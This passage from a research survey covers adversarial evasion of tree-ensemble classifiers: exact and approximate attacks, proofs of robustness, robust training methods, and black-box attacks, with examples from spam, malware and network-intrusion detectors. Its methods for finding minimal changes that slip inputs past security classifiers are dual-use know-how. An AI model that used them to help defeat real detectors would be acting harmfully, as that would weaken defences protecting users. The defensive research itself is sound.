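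The two tree ensembles ranked as the least robust under every distance measure, and negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough to evade them. The ranking is less certain for the neural network and the support vector machine, because the researchers had no exact method for these two and used attacks that may have missed closer evasions. The evasion distances for the other five models are exact.

Class overlap in the data cannot explain this ranking. All seven models learned from the same images, and the attacks started from the same 100 test images, so any overlap between 2s and 6s was the same for every model. The plain linear models made six times as many errors as the boosted trees but were harder to evade. How a model divides the space between the classes must therefore account for much of the difference.

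Later figures from Zhang and colleagues support this. On the same two digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, evading ordinary boosted trees required an average L-infinity change of 0.065, compared with 0.313 for boosted trees trained to resist attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues also hardened a boosted model, which increased the L0 change needed to evade it but decreased the change needed under the other distance measures.

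These results cover only one pair of digits. The researchers chose it partly because pixels can vary independently of each other, while features of emails or network connections often cannot. They also tuned each model only for accuracy.

### Searching only some of the regions

Yang and colleagues' faster method searches only regions that contain training samples. It takes the training samples closest to the input that have a different label, finds the region containing each one, and computes the point in each region closest to the input. Any evasion it finds changes the classifier's prediction, so its distance from the input is an upper bound on the minimum evasion distance. The method misses any closer region that contains none of these samples.

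Zhang and colleagues search over leaf tuples. A leaf tuple is the list of leaves an input reaches, one per tree. The attack starts from any input that the model puts in another class. At each step, it considers tuples that differ from the current one by one leaf, as long as the leaves' boxes still share a region and the model still gives the wrong class there. It moves to the tuple whose shared region is closest to the original input, and stops when no such change brings it closer.

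In the three-tree forest, suppose the attacker wants to find the benign point nearest to (7, 6) in L1 distance and starts the search at (3, 3), where all three trees vote benign. The closest point in that box is (4, 5), at a distance of 4. Switching tree A to its malicious leaf allows x1 to rise to 6, and the search reaches (6, 5), at the optimal distance of 2. A search that starts at (3, 8) gets stuck at (4, 6), at a distance of 3, because switching tree A would create a second malicious vote and switching tree B to benign would increase the distance. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues run the attack from 20 random starting points.

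They also prove that when the search stops, the attacker cannot do better by combining rejected changes that would each have brought the input closer. Each of those changes alone lowers the score too much for the evasion to succeed, and the losses add up when several are made together. A better evasion can still exist if reaching it requires a change that does not bring the input closer by itself.

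The table compares average L-infinity costs for ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Exact cost | Leaf-tuple search | Regions with training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.247 |
| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.113 |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.074 |
| covtype | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.086 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.963 |
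| MNIST, ten digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.983 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.607 |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.099 |

The exact average distances for covtype, ten-digit MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS cover only 50 inputs because the solver was slow. Leaf-tuple search took less than half a second per input on every dataset and found evasions at most 2.15 times as far away as the closest one. On random forests under L2 distance, its average distance was within 7 per cent of the exact average.

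The last column is informative about class overlap. A region is at least as close to the input as any sample inside it, so if a training sample of another class lay very close to the input, searching that sample's region would find a short evasion. On MNIST, reaching a region with a training image of the other digit required changing at least one pixel by almost its full range, while the largest pixel change in the shortest evasion averaged 0.065. The nearest region of the other class must usually have contained no training image of that digit. These empty regions arise where leaves from many trees happen to intersect, and training never tests the sum of those leaves' values against a real sample.

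On the breast cancer data, by contrast, searching the occupied regions gave nearly the exact distance. With many features, samples can also be far apart even where the distributions overlap, so a large gap on HIGGS does not rule out class overlap. The case against overlap is stronger for the 2s and 6s, which accurate models confuse only about once in 400 images.

Earlier results can speed up later searches when the same model has to be attacked many times. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues used the exact method to construct 10,000 evasions each for MNIST and webspam. Fewer than 10 per cent of the features changed in more than 5 per cent of the evasions. L-infinity distance does not increase when more features change by the same amount, so it does not favour evasions that change only a few.

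One method fixes the features that evasions rarely change and removes the branches that the input can no longer reach. Any evasion of this smaller ensemble also works on the full one. If the restricted search finds nothing, a full search is still needed, because an evasion might require changing one of the fixed features. Across ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the restricted search used 17 per cent of the features on average and succeeded in about 90 per cent of the cases where an evasion existed within the allowed distance. Running the full search only when the restricted one failed missed no evasions and was about four times as fast on average as always running the full search. However, the evasion that the restricted search finds may not be the closest, so the method can overstate the distance to the nearest evasion.

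Cascioli and colleagues suggest that some parts of an ensemble react disproportionately to small changes. The recurring features are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. A feature might recur because training put too many thresholds on it or because the classes overlap along it.

### Proving that no closer evasion exists

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest evasion, but a failed attack proves nothing about robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no input within a given distance changes the prediction. The simplest proof takes, for each tree separately, the leaf value least favorable to the correct class that the attacker can reach within that distance, and adds up these values. If the total still gives the correct class, no evasion exists within that distance.

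This bound can be too cautious because a single input may not be able to reach the worst leaf of every tree. Suppose x1 is 7, one tree votes benign only if x1 is at most 6, another votes benign only if x1 is above 8, and a third always votes malicious. With a budget slightly above 1, the attacker can reach a benign leaf in either of the first two trees, so the bound cannot rule out an evasion. But no value of x1 meets both conditions, so the forest always predicts malicious.

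Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat leaves as the nodes of a graph and join leaves of different trees if their boxes intersect. When every pair in a set of axis-aligned boxes intersects, all the boxes share a point. A clique, which is a set of leaves that are all joined to each other, therefore corresponds to exactly one region of the ensemble if it contains one leaf from each tree. The most dangerous region is the one whose clique has the worst total value. Finding it exactly can take too long, but partial searches of the graph give valid lower bounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original method covered L-infinity distance and later work extended it to other norms.

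Veritas, a program by Devos, Meert and Davis, searches a similar graph. For a given budget, it looks for the input with the most confident wrong prediction, which is not necessarily the closest evasion. As Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) explain in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, the program starts with the box of all inputs within the budget and fixes the leaf of one tree at a time, which shrinks the box. For the remaining trees, it assumes the attacker gets the best leaf values still reachable within the box. This estimate never understates what the attacker can achieve, so with enough time and memory the search finds the optimum. If that input gets the correct class, the budget is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest evasion. In practice, Veritas usually stops at a solution within a set tolerance of the optimum.

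Ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split, are much easier to check. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Andriushchenko and Hein that the exact robustness of boosted stumps can be computed in polynomial time. Under L-infinity distance, this is because each stump depends on one feature, so the attacker can choose the best value for each feature separately. The three-tree forest consists of stumps, and from (7, 6) with a budget of 1, the best value for x1 is 6 and the best value for x2 is 5, which together give the evasion at (6, 5). Under L1 distance, the features share one budget, so the attacker has to weigh changes to one feature against changes to the others.

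Deeper trees are also manageable if the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are always more than 2r apart, where r is the attacker's L-infinity budget. The attacker can move each feature only within an interval of width 2r, which then contains thresholds from at most one tree. The attacker's choices for one tree therefore don't affect any other tree, so adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf gives the exact answer. This condition restricts where training can place splits. Cascioli and colleagues note that current methods for training ensembles that allow fast verification reduce accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

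### More than two classes

With several classes, an input's evasion distance is the distance to the nearest region of any other class. We can compute it by comparing the correct class with each other class separately, finding the closest input at which the other class outscores the correct one, and taking the smallest of these distances. A third class might score even higher at that input, but the prediction would still be wrong.

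With more classes, an input can be misclassified in more ways. Zhang and colleagues measured an exact L-infinity distance on MNIST of 0.065 for 2s against 6s, but only 0.014 for all ten digits. Part of this difference may come from using different ensembles.

An attacker who wants a file assigned to a particular class has a harder task. For example, a detector might sort files into benign files and several malware families. Moving a file from one malware family to another counts as an evasion under the usual definition, but it doesn't help an attacker who needs the file to pass as benign. If two malware families overlap heavily, a very small change can be enough to move a file from one to the other, even though all the files in both families are far from the benign region.

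Pairwise comparisons can give the wrong answer for these targeted attacks. Devos and colleagues prove this with a three-class forest that uses age, height and body mass index. For a person aged 32 with a height of 175 and a body mass index of 20, the totals for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 15, 6 and 18. At a height of 201, they are 16, 20 and 8. Class 0 beats class 1 in the first case and class 2 in the second, but no input makes it beat both. An attacker who wants class 0 therefore can't succeed, although each pairwise comparison has a solution. On benchmark datasets, they found that the pairwise approach gave incorrect results 7 to 30 per cent of the time. Their version of Veritas avoids the problem by maximising the gap between the target class's total and the highest total among the other classes.

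### The fewest features that change a prediction

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert the whole forest into a logical circuit for each class. They use these circuits to compute the smallest number of features that must change to alter a prediction (the L0 distance), and to find every set of changes of that size that alters it. Their method also works with more than two classes.

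The circuit represents each tree as a formula that is true if the tree votes for the class. A sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts a list in order, then sorts the formulas' values. Since each value is true or false, the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so the network consists entirely of logical operations. With three trees, the second output is true exactly when at least two trees vote for the class.

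For the three-tree forest, the formula for malicious simplifies to

$$(x_1 > 4) \;\text{ and }\; (x_1 > 6 \;\text{ or }\; x_2 > 5).$$

Making an "and" false requires making only one part false, so its distance is the smaller of the two parts' distances. Making an "or" false requires making both parts false, so their distances are added. At (7, 6), making the first bracket false requires changing only x1, while the second requires changing both features. The L0 distance is therefore 1, which matches the integer program's result. Adding distances is valid only if the two sides of an "or" share no features. Ji and Darwiche convert the circuit into a form that guarantees this, which is the slow step. The average time per class ranged from half a second to 53 minutes, depending on the dataset.

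They tested forests of 9 to 100 trees on 19 datasets, with a maximum depth of 4 and up to 100 test inputs per dataset. On average, changing between 1.00 and 1.90 features was enough to change the prediction. A forest for the wine-recog dataset classified all 27 test samples correctly, but changing an average of 1.41 of the 13 features was enough to change its predictions.

These low numbers are weak evidence about class overlap, because L0 distance allows a feature to change by any amount. On the iris dataset, which has four measurements of each flower, changing one was always enough to change the predicted class. This could happen even if the species were far apart, as long as a single measurement distinguished them. After a large enough change to that measurement, the data might describe a flower of another species.

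### Narrow strips of another class

The nearest region of another class can also be very thin, and evasion cost measures only the distance to the region, not its width. In the modified forest from the first section, the glitch near (4.1, 6) is a benign strip 0.1 wide, so lowering x1 by more than 0.2 makes the prediction malicious again. An attacker who can set x1 exactly can land in the strip, but one whose changes are rounded or imprecise may overshoot it.

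Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with an integer program based on the one by Kantchelian and colleagues. They prove that deciding whether an ensemble contains a glitch is NP-complete even if its trees are only 4 deep. Their tool, Vikriti, nevertheless found glitches in almost every model they took from the literature. In most cases, it handled large ensembles with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features in about an hour and a half.

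A glitch is not always an error by the model. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples from ijcnn1, the labels of nearby training points support the back-and-forth change in the prediction. In another, the data support a change of class but not the change back. The integer program uses only the trained trees and cannot distinguish these cases, so they had to compare the glitches with the training data.

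## Training experiments that separate classes or change how trees split

Evasion may be easier on datasets whose classes lie close together, but comparing datasets can't show whether closeness is the cause, because they differ in many other ways. Changing one step of training and then measuring again how hard the model is to evade gives better evidence about causes. Some researchers remove samples that lie too close to another class, while others keep every sample and change how the trees choose their splits.

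### Removing close samples before training

Adversarial pruning removes the fewest samples needed to keep different classes at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. Yang and colleagues designed it to approximate the r-optimal classifier. The six samples used earlier are benign at 1, 2 and 5 and malicious at 3, 6 and 9. An ordinary tree separates them with splits at 2.5, 4 and 5.5, and a sample must move 1.17 on average to change its predicted class. With r = 1, pruning can remove the samples at 3 and 5. A single split at 4 then separates the rest, and the samples that the new tree classifies correctly must move 3 on average.

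The average rises 2.6-fold, partly because the new tree misclassifies the samples at 3 and 5, which removes them from the average. For the other four samples, the average only doubles, from 1.5 to 3.

Yang and colleagues score defences the same way. They measure how far an attack must move an input to get it misclassified, average this distance over 100 test inputs that the defended model classifies correctly, and divide by the same average for an undefended model. They used L-infinity distance, r = 0.3, and nine two-class datasets with features scaled to between 0 and 1. For the image datasets, they first reduced the pixels to 25 combined features. The table shows the ratios for pruning and for robust splitting, which changes how trees choose splits but not the training data.

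| Dataset | Forest, pruning | Forest, robust splitting | Single tree, pruning | Single tree, robust splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 1.04 | 1.12 | 2.37 | 5.86 |
| cancer | 1.26 | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| covtype | 2.13 | 1.01 | 4.51 | 2.73 |
| diabetes | 2.22 | 1.25 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | 1.41 | 1.23 | 2.06 | 3.03 |
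| fourclass | 3.59 | 1.92 | 3.04 | 1.23 |
| halfmoon | 1.82 | 1.01 | 2.58 | 1.98 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 3.97 |

With pruning, an attacker had to change inputs by 1.04 to 3.59 times as much to evade each forest. Pruning did better than robust splitting on seven of the nine datasets for forests and on six for single trees.

The forest results are less reliable than the single-tree results. Yang and colleagues could compute the exact distance to the nearest evasion for single trees, but for forests they used their faster attack, which searches only regions that contain training samples. On the undefended forest for Fashion-MNIST 3 against 5, this attack found evasions at an average distance of 0.246, while a black-box attack found them at 0.188. Pruning may also weaken the faster attack, because it removes the training samples closest to the other class. If the attack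 uses only the remaining samples, it searches regions further away, and the pruned forest looks more robust than it is.

The ratios also don't measure the loss of accuracy. In the six-sample example, the number of samples the tree classifies correctly falls from six to four. With r = 0.3, any two remaining samples of different classes must differ by at least 0.6 on some feature, which is more than half of that feature's range. The closest such pair in the diabetes data is 0.11 apart. Yang and colleagues chose 0.3 to balance robustness and accuracy, but using this method for a spam filter might remove the spam that most resembles legitimate mail from the training data.

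### Scoring splits under attack

Ordinary training scores a split by how well it separates the classes. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced robust splitting, which assumes that an attacker will move samples across the threshold to make the score as bad as possible. Training then picks the split with the best worst-case score. Whether a sample can cross depends only on whether its value for the split feature is within the attacker's budget of the threshold.

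A common score is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A side with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. A split's score is the average of its two sides' scores, weighted by the number of samples, and lower is better. The scores for the six samples and a budget of 1 are as follows.

| Threshold | Ordinary score | Worst score under attack |
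|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the split at 2.5, the left side holds two benign samples and has an impurity of 0. The right side holds one benign and three malicious samples, with an impurity of 0.375. It has four of the six samples, so the weighted score is 0.25. Under attack, the samples at 2 and 3 can swap sides, which leaves equal numbers of both classes on each side, so the split no longer separates them. With the split at 7.5, no sample can cross, so the score stays at 0.40. Ordinary training therefore picks 2.5 or 5.5, and robust splitting picks 7.5.

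The split at 7.5 classifies four of the six samples correctly wherever the attacker moves them, the most any classifier can achieve at this budget. The split at 2.5 classifies five correctly without an attack but only three under attack. However, the split at 7.5 labels the malicious samples at 3 and 6 benign even if the attacker doesn't move them. Robust splitting treats a benign sample pushed into the malicious region as just as bad as a successful evasion, so it may accept missed attacks to avoid false alarms.

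Finding the worst case exactly is slow, because n samples that an attacker can move across a threshold can be divided between its two sides in 2^n ways, so the original method uses approximations. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead take these samples one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the score worse. On four datasets, this found a more damaging arrangement than the original method did for between 88 and almost 100 per cent of the splits considered.

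They also compared random forests trained in all three ways, using the exact attack. The costs are average L-infinity distances.

| Dataset | Cost, ordinary | Cost, robust splitting | Cost, one-at-a-time method | Accuracy, in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 99.27, 99.27, 98.54 |
| cod-rna | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 96.54, 92.63, 89.44 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 97.92, 93.86, 92.26 |
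| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.041 | 0.190 | 0.266 | 99.35, 99.25, 99.35 |

With robust splitting, evading the MNIST forest required perturbations more than six times as large, and the forest lost no accuracy. Forest size might explain some of the difference, because the ordinary forest had 20 trees and the hardened one had 100. For boosted trees, robust splitting increased the required perturbation roughly fivefold, which size can't explain because both models had 1,000 trees and the same accuracy.

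The gain on ijcnn1 is less impressive. About 90.5 per cent of its test samples belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class would reach that accuracy and be impossible to evade. The hardened forest scored 92.26 per cent and rarely predicted the other class, which may account for much of its higher resistance to evasion.

These gains from robust splitting are much larger than the ones Yang and colleagues measured for forests. The approximate attack may explain part of the difference. If it overstates how much an input must change to evade the forest, and does so more for the undefended forest than for the defended one, the measured improvement will be smaller than the real one. Yang and colleagues also used 25 combined features instead of raw pixels, and they set the budget for robust splitting to 0.3 on every dataset, which may be far too large for some. On cod-rna, the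 best forest reached 79.5 per cent validation accuracy with a budget of 0.2 and 91 per cent with a budget of 0.03.

### Specifying what the attacker can do

Robust splitting assumes that the attacker can move every feature equally far in both directions and can move samples of both classes. TREANT, a method by Calzavara and colleagues, lets the user describe the attacker with rules. Each rule specifies a change to a feature and how much of the attacker's total budget it uses. TREANT directly minimises the model's error under attack and restricts how the tree grows so that further splits don't make it less robust. Training takes much longer because TREANT computes every possible attack in advance and runs a numerical solver for each split.

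Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, designed GROOT as a faster alternative. The user sets how far each feature can increase or decrease and whether only malicious samples move. GROOT then finds the worst Gini score with a formula instead of a search. If L₀ and L₁ are the benign and malicious samples that stay on the left, R₀ and R₁ those that stay on the right, and I₁ the malicious samples that can go either way, the attacker does the most damage by placing

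$$x' = \frac{L_0(R_1 + I_1) - L_1R_0}{L_0 + R_0}$$

of the movable samples on the left. This makes the mix of classes the same on both sides. If x′ is not a whole number, GROOT compares the two nearest ones, and the attacker cannot place more than I₁ samples or fewer than none.

In the six-sample example, suppose only malicious samples move and the budget is 0.75. At a threshold of 2.5, only the sample at 3 can cross, so I₁ is 1. The other counts are L₀ = 2, R₀ = 1, L₁ = 0 and R₁ = 2. The formula gives x′ = 2, but only one sample can cross. Moving it to the left raises the score from 0.25 to 0.44.

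A threshold of 2 would have been safer. It divides the training samples the same way, but the malicious sample at 3 can only move down to 2.25, so it can't cross the threshold and the score stays at 0.25. GROOT can find such thresholds because it tries each sample's position and both ends of its perturbation range as thresholds, while many tree-building programs try only the midpoint between neighbouring samples.

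After choosing a split, GROOT sends some of the moved samples to the other side, so it trains later splits on data that the attacker has already changed. Another setting, ρ, limits the share of samples within reach that can move. A user might lower ρ for malware detection if only some malware authors are likely to alter their code. Vos and Verwer report that GROOT is about a hundred times as fast as TREANT and has competitive accuracy under attack.

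### Training on evasions

A more familiar defence is to generate evasions, label them correctly and train on them. Kantchelian and colleagues do this for boosted trees and call it adversarial boosting. Before each round, they attack the current model and add the evasions to the training data, so the next tree learns to correct the model's errors on them. Because the exact attack is too slow for this, they use an approximate one that changes as few features as possible. It produced more than 11 million altered digits in their experiment.

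Hardening did not reduce the model's accuracy. It made the model harder to evade under L0 distance but easier to evade under the other distances. One likely explanation is that a model can resist changes to a few pixels by relying a little on each of many pixels, which may make it easier to fool with slight changes to many pixels.

Yang and colleagues tried a simpler version on forests, attacking each training sample once and retraining on the results. The perturbation needed to evade the forest changed by a factor of between 0.87 and 1.19, and on three of the nine datasets the forest became slightly easier to evade. A forest can classify the added points correctly and still be evaded at other points nearby. Robust splitting avoids this weakness because it considers every sample that an attacker could move across each threshold, not just the evasions that one attack found.

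### Properties of trees that are hard to evade

Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, asked whether trees could become harder to evade without simulating attacks during training. The thesis proposes three properties that might matter when an attacker wants a malicious sample to pass as benign:

- how many different features appear on the paths to benign leaves
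- the shortest distance from a malicious leaf to a benign one
- the share of malicious training samples in the benign region

The last property is closest to class overlap, while the distance between leaves depends on where training places the thresholds.

Buijs trained 100 trees on each of two datasets and measured how strongly each property correlated with robustness. On the diabetes data, trees that forced the attacker to change more features also took a larger L1 change to evade (correlation 0.57), but this is partly built into the measure, since L1 distance adds up the changes to all features. The wine data showed no clear relationship. On both datasets, trees with a larger share of malicious samples in the benign region missed more attacks (correlations 0.41 and 0.73). This is almost to be expected, because malicious inputs that resemble those samples get through without any changes.

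The distance between leaves showed no correlation, but the test could hardly have detected one because the shortest distance was practically zero in every tree. It was this small because most malicious leaves share a parent with a benign leaf, so only a single threshold separates them.

Buijs then changed the trees, first by drawing a box around the benign training samples in each benign leaf and labeling anything in the leaf but outside the box malicious. Two new splitting criteria use these boxes. One picks the split that leaves the fewest malicious samples inside the boxes, and the other picks the split whose threshold is farthest from them. The table gives the average L1 distance a sample must move to evade a single tree, and covers only malicious samples.

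| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Boxes only | Boxes, fewest malicious samples | Boxes, greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.161 | 0.223 |
| breast-cancer | 0.042 | 0.788 | 1.074 | 1.330 |
| diabetes | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| ionosphere | 0.180 | 0.726 | 1.314 | 0.855 |
| wine | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.139 |

The boxes alone raised the cost of evasion on every dataset. On the breast cancer data it became almost 19 times as high, while accuracy fell only from 95.7 to 94.2 per cent. The increase came entirely from relabelling space in which the tree saw no benign samples, since the boxes neither remove training samples nor move thresholds. Ordinary trees label much of this empty space benign, and an attacker can enter it by barely crossing a threshold.

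The defence increased false alarms, because new benign inputs can also fall outside the boxes. On the banknote data, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 89.1 per cent. The criterion that maximises distance reduced accuracy even more on the diabetes data, from 75.3 to 64.9 per cent.

Buijs also built forests of five trees that mixed the new criteria with ordinary Gini splits. One version used the criterion that minimises malicious samples and chose whichever kind of split offered the larger gain. This raised the L1 cost from 0.298 to 1.380 on the breast cancer data, with no change in accuracy, and from 0.036 to 0.058 on the wine data, where accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points.

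Forests of ten trees had an average accuracy under attack 2.9 points higher over three datasets than a method by Vos that simulates attacks. Nearly all of this lead came from the ionosphere dataset, where the difference was four of 36 test samples. Vos's method did better on the wine data. The thesis therefore gives good evidence that trees can become harder to evade without simulated attacks, but weak evidence that this works better than simulating them.

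### Relying on a few features

A forest may also be easy to evade because many of its trees use the same feature. In the three-tree forest from the first section, trees A and C both test x1. Lowering x1 far enough changes both votes and therefore the forest's prediction. This can happen even if the classes are far apart.

One remedy is to even out how often the trees use each feature. Buijs describes an earlier method that does this by weighting features differently when a random forest chooses its splits. The attacker then has to change more features to alter the same number of votes, although the method doesn't guarantee any particular number of features.

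Allowing each feature in only one tree guarantees that changing k features alters at most k votes, however large the changes are. If 11 trees vote nine to two for malicious, an attacker has to change at least four votes, and therefore at least four features. The vote tally thus gives a lower bound on the L0 distance (the number of features changed), which it does not do in an ordinary forest, where trees can share features.

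The guarantee implies little about robustness under the other distances. An attacker limited to a small L-infinity distance can change every feature at once and might alter every vote if the thresholds are close. Dividing the features also leaves each tree with less information. If two classes differ only in how two features combine, no tree that uses just one of them can separate the classes.

Relying on a few features is therefore a different weakness from having badly placed thresholds, and fixing one can leave the other in place or make it worse. Adversarial boosting, for example, increased the number of features an attacker had to change to evade the model (the L0 distance) but decreased the other evasion distances.

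### Giving features different prices

The cost-aware method of Chen and colleagues trains trees to resist an attacker who can change some features more easily than others. An expert rates the cost of increasing each feature, and separately the cost of decreasing it, as negligible, low, medium or high. Each category limits how far the attacker can move a sample, and training scores splits under these limits.

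They tested it on a detector for spam links on Twitter, with about 296,000 training samples and 25 features. Spammers can easily add domains to the chain of redirects between a tweet and its landing page, so increasing the number of domains has a negligible cost. Spreading landing pages over more IP addresses has a high cost, because spammers must rent more servers from hosts that tolerate criminal content. Posting more tweets has a medium cost, because an unusually active account attracts attention.

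The model with the highest reported gain was trained with negligible-cost features allowed to change by up to 0.12 of their range, low-cost ones by 0.06 and medium-cost ones by 0.03, while high-cost features stayed fixed. The researchers evaluated it with an exact attack that minimised the weighted sum of the changes, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 for the first three categories. The table compares it with an ordinarily trained model, models trained with robust splitting at different L-infinity budgets, and two other cost-aware models.

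| Training | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38 | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| Robust splitting, budget 0.03 | 96.59 | 5.49 | 0.080 |
| Robust splitting, budget 0.05 | 94.51 | 7.27 | 0.133 |
| Robust splitting, budget 0.1 | 91.89 | 11.96 | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, limits 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.54 | 4.09 | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, limits 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.82 | 2.65 | 0.104 |
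| Cost-aware, limits 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 | 93.85 | 9.62 | 0.034 |

Hardening the model raised the attack cost from 0.010 to 0.106 but also produced more false positives. The rates in the table correspond to about 630 false positives among the 71,070 benign test samples for the ordinary model and about 2,900 for the hardened one.

Most of this gain does not depend on knowing the prices. Robust splitting with a budget of 0.03 raised the attack cost eightfold at about the same accuracy, and larger budgets raised it more than cost-aware training did. Knowing the prices mainly reduces errors at a given attack cost. The model with limits of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 had almost the same attack cost as the model with the highest gain, and less than half the false positive rate of any robust-splitting model. The ordinary model had 30 trees, while the others had 150, which may account for part of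 the difference between them.

Training against a stronger attacker does not always help. When the limits on the attacker were nearly three times those used for the best model, the attack cost fell to 0.034 and the false positive rate more than doubled. When limits are very wide, most samples can probably cross most thresholds, so the worst-case scores no longer distinguish good splits from bad ones.

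### Telling close classes from badly placed thresholds

The MNIST results are the clearest evidence that split thresholds affect how easily a forest can be evaded. All the forests learned from the same images, so class overlap can't explain why the hardened forest was over six times as hard to evade as the ordinary one at the same accuracy.

On cod-rna, the size of the change needed to evade the forest only doubled, and the forest's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 89.4 per cent. Conflicting pairs would produce both results, but the training method may also have missed a forest that was both accurate and robust. The matching ceiling for the same data and budget would help distinguish these explanations. If it were well above the forest's robust accuracy, the data would not be the main constraint.

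Pruning training samples changes the tree's thresholds as well as the overlap between classes, so it does not test overlap alone. In the six-sample example, removing the samples at 3 and 5 also eliminated the splits at 2.5 and 5.5. Removing the samples at 3 and 6 would leave a gap between 5 and 9, which an ordinary tree would split at 7. Robust splitting put its threshold at 7.5 without removing any samples. Evasion is harder after pruning, which therefore shows that close samples lead ordinary training to place fragile thresholds. It does not show that the classes must be separated before a tree can avoid such thresholds.

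Removing any samples also tends to produce smaller trees. A fairer test would compare pruning with randomly removing the same number of samples, using trees of the same size and measuring the exact minimum perturbation needed for evasion on the same test inputs. If only pruning increased that minimum, the likely reason would be the closeness of the removed samples.

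## Attacks that see only a forest's answers

In *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, Sirait and Triwinarko attacked a random forest that separates malicious network connections from normal ones. One attack never succeeded, but another, against the same forest with the same features, succeeded on 99.9 per cent of the connections it was tried on. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the forest was robust.

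Both were black-box attacks, which can only send inputs to a model and observe its output. The output may be a score, such as the probability that a connection is malicious, or only a label. The success of such an attack depends on where the nearest boundary lies and on how well its search handles the forest's box-shaped decision regions. The effect of the search is a large part of why results on forests differ between studies.

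### Small steps inside a box

ZOO, the attack that failed, estimates a gradient by changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in the model's score by the size of the step. Suppose an attacker starts at (7, 6) and tries this on the three-tree forest with a step of 0.1, where the score is the share of trees voting malicious. All three trees still vote malicious at (7.1, 6), (6.9, 6), (7, 6.1) and (7, 5.9). Every estimated slope is zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow, although lowering both features by 1 would evade the forest.

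The estimates are also zero at (6.2, 5.2), where evasion requires an L-infinity change of 0.2, and at (9, 6), where it requires a change of 3. A zero estimate means only that no threshold lies within 0.1 of the input along either feature. A step of 1 would work better at (7, 6), because lowering either feature by 1 removes a malicious vote. An attacker who tried only increases would see no change at any step size.

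Labels give even less information than scores. One tree can change its vote without changing the majority, so a small step may cross a threshold and leave the label the same. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) makes the general point that small input changes do not affect labels. It introduced an attack that needs only labels and applied it to boosted trees.

### Searching with labels alone

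Label-only attacks, also called decision-based attacks, usually start from an input that the model already puts in another class. The attacker repeatedly halves the line between this input and the original to find the decision boundary, then looks for a boundary point closer to the original. HopSkipJump, a common attack of this kind, makes small random changes to the boundary point and uses which ones change the label to estimate which way the boundary faces.

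In the three-tree forest, suppose the original is (7, 6) and the attacker knows that (3, 3) is benign. A binary search along the line between them leads to (5.67, 5), where trees B and C switch to benign. Raising x1 to 6 keeps the benign label and gives (6, 5), the benign point closest to the original under L1.

This search can fail when regions interleave. Take the modified forest from the first section, where tree C votes malicious if x1 is below 3.9. When x2 is above 5, the only benign inputs lie in the strip where x1 is between 3.9 and 4. When x2 is at most 5, everything is benign. From (4.1, 6), the smallest evasion lowers x1 by 0.1. An attacker who starts from the benign input (3, 4) tests the midpoint (3.55, 5), which is benign, and then (3.825, 5.5), which is malicious. The search continues between these two points and never tests the strip, which is closer to (4.1, 6).

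The attacker can then restore x1 and reach (4.1, 5), at an L1 distance of 1. To get from there to the strip along the boundary, the attacker must first lower x1 to 4, which increases the distance to 1.1. A search that accepts only improvements therefore stops at a distance of 1, which is a valid upper bound on the minimum evasion distance but ten times its true value.

Zhang and colleagues measured how loose such bounds can be on a boosted model for ten-digit MNIST with 200 trees per class. Two label-only attacks, SignOPT and HopSkipJump, found evasions 13.93 and 8.36 times as far away as the exact L-infinity minimum. Cube, a black-box attack that makes random changes, found evasions 4 times as far away as the minimum. The exact minimum averaged 0.014 of the pixel range, so an estimate from SignOPT alone would have been about 0.2.

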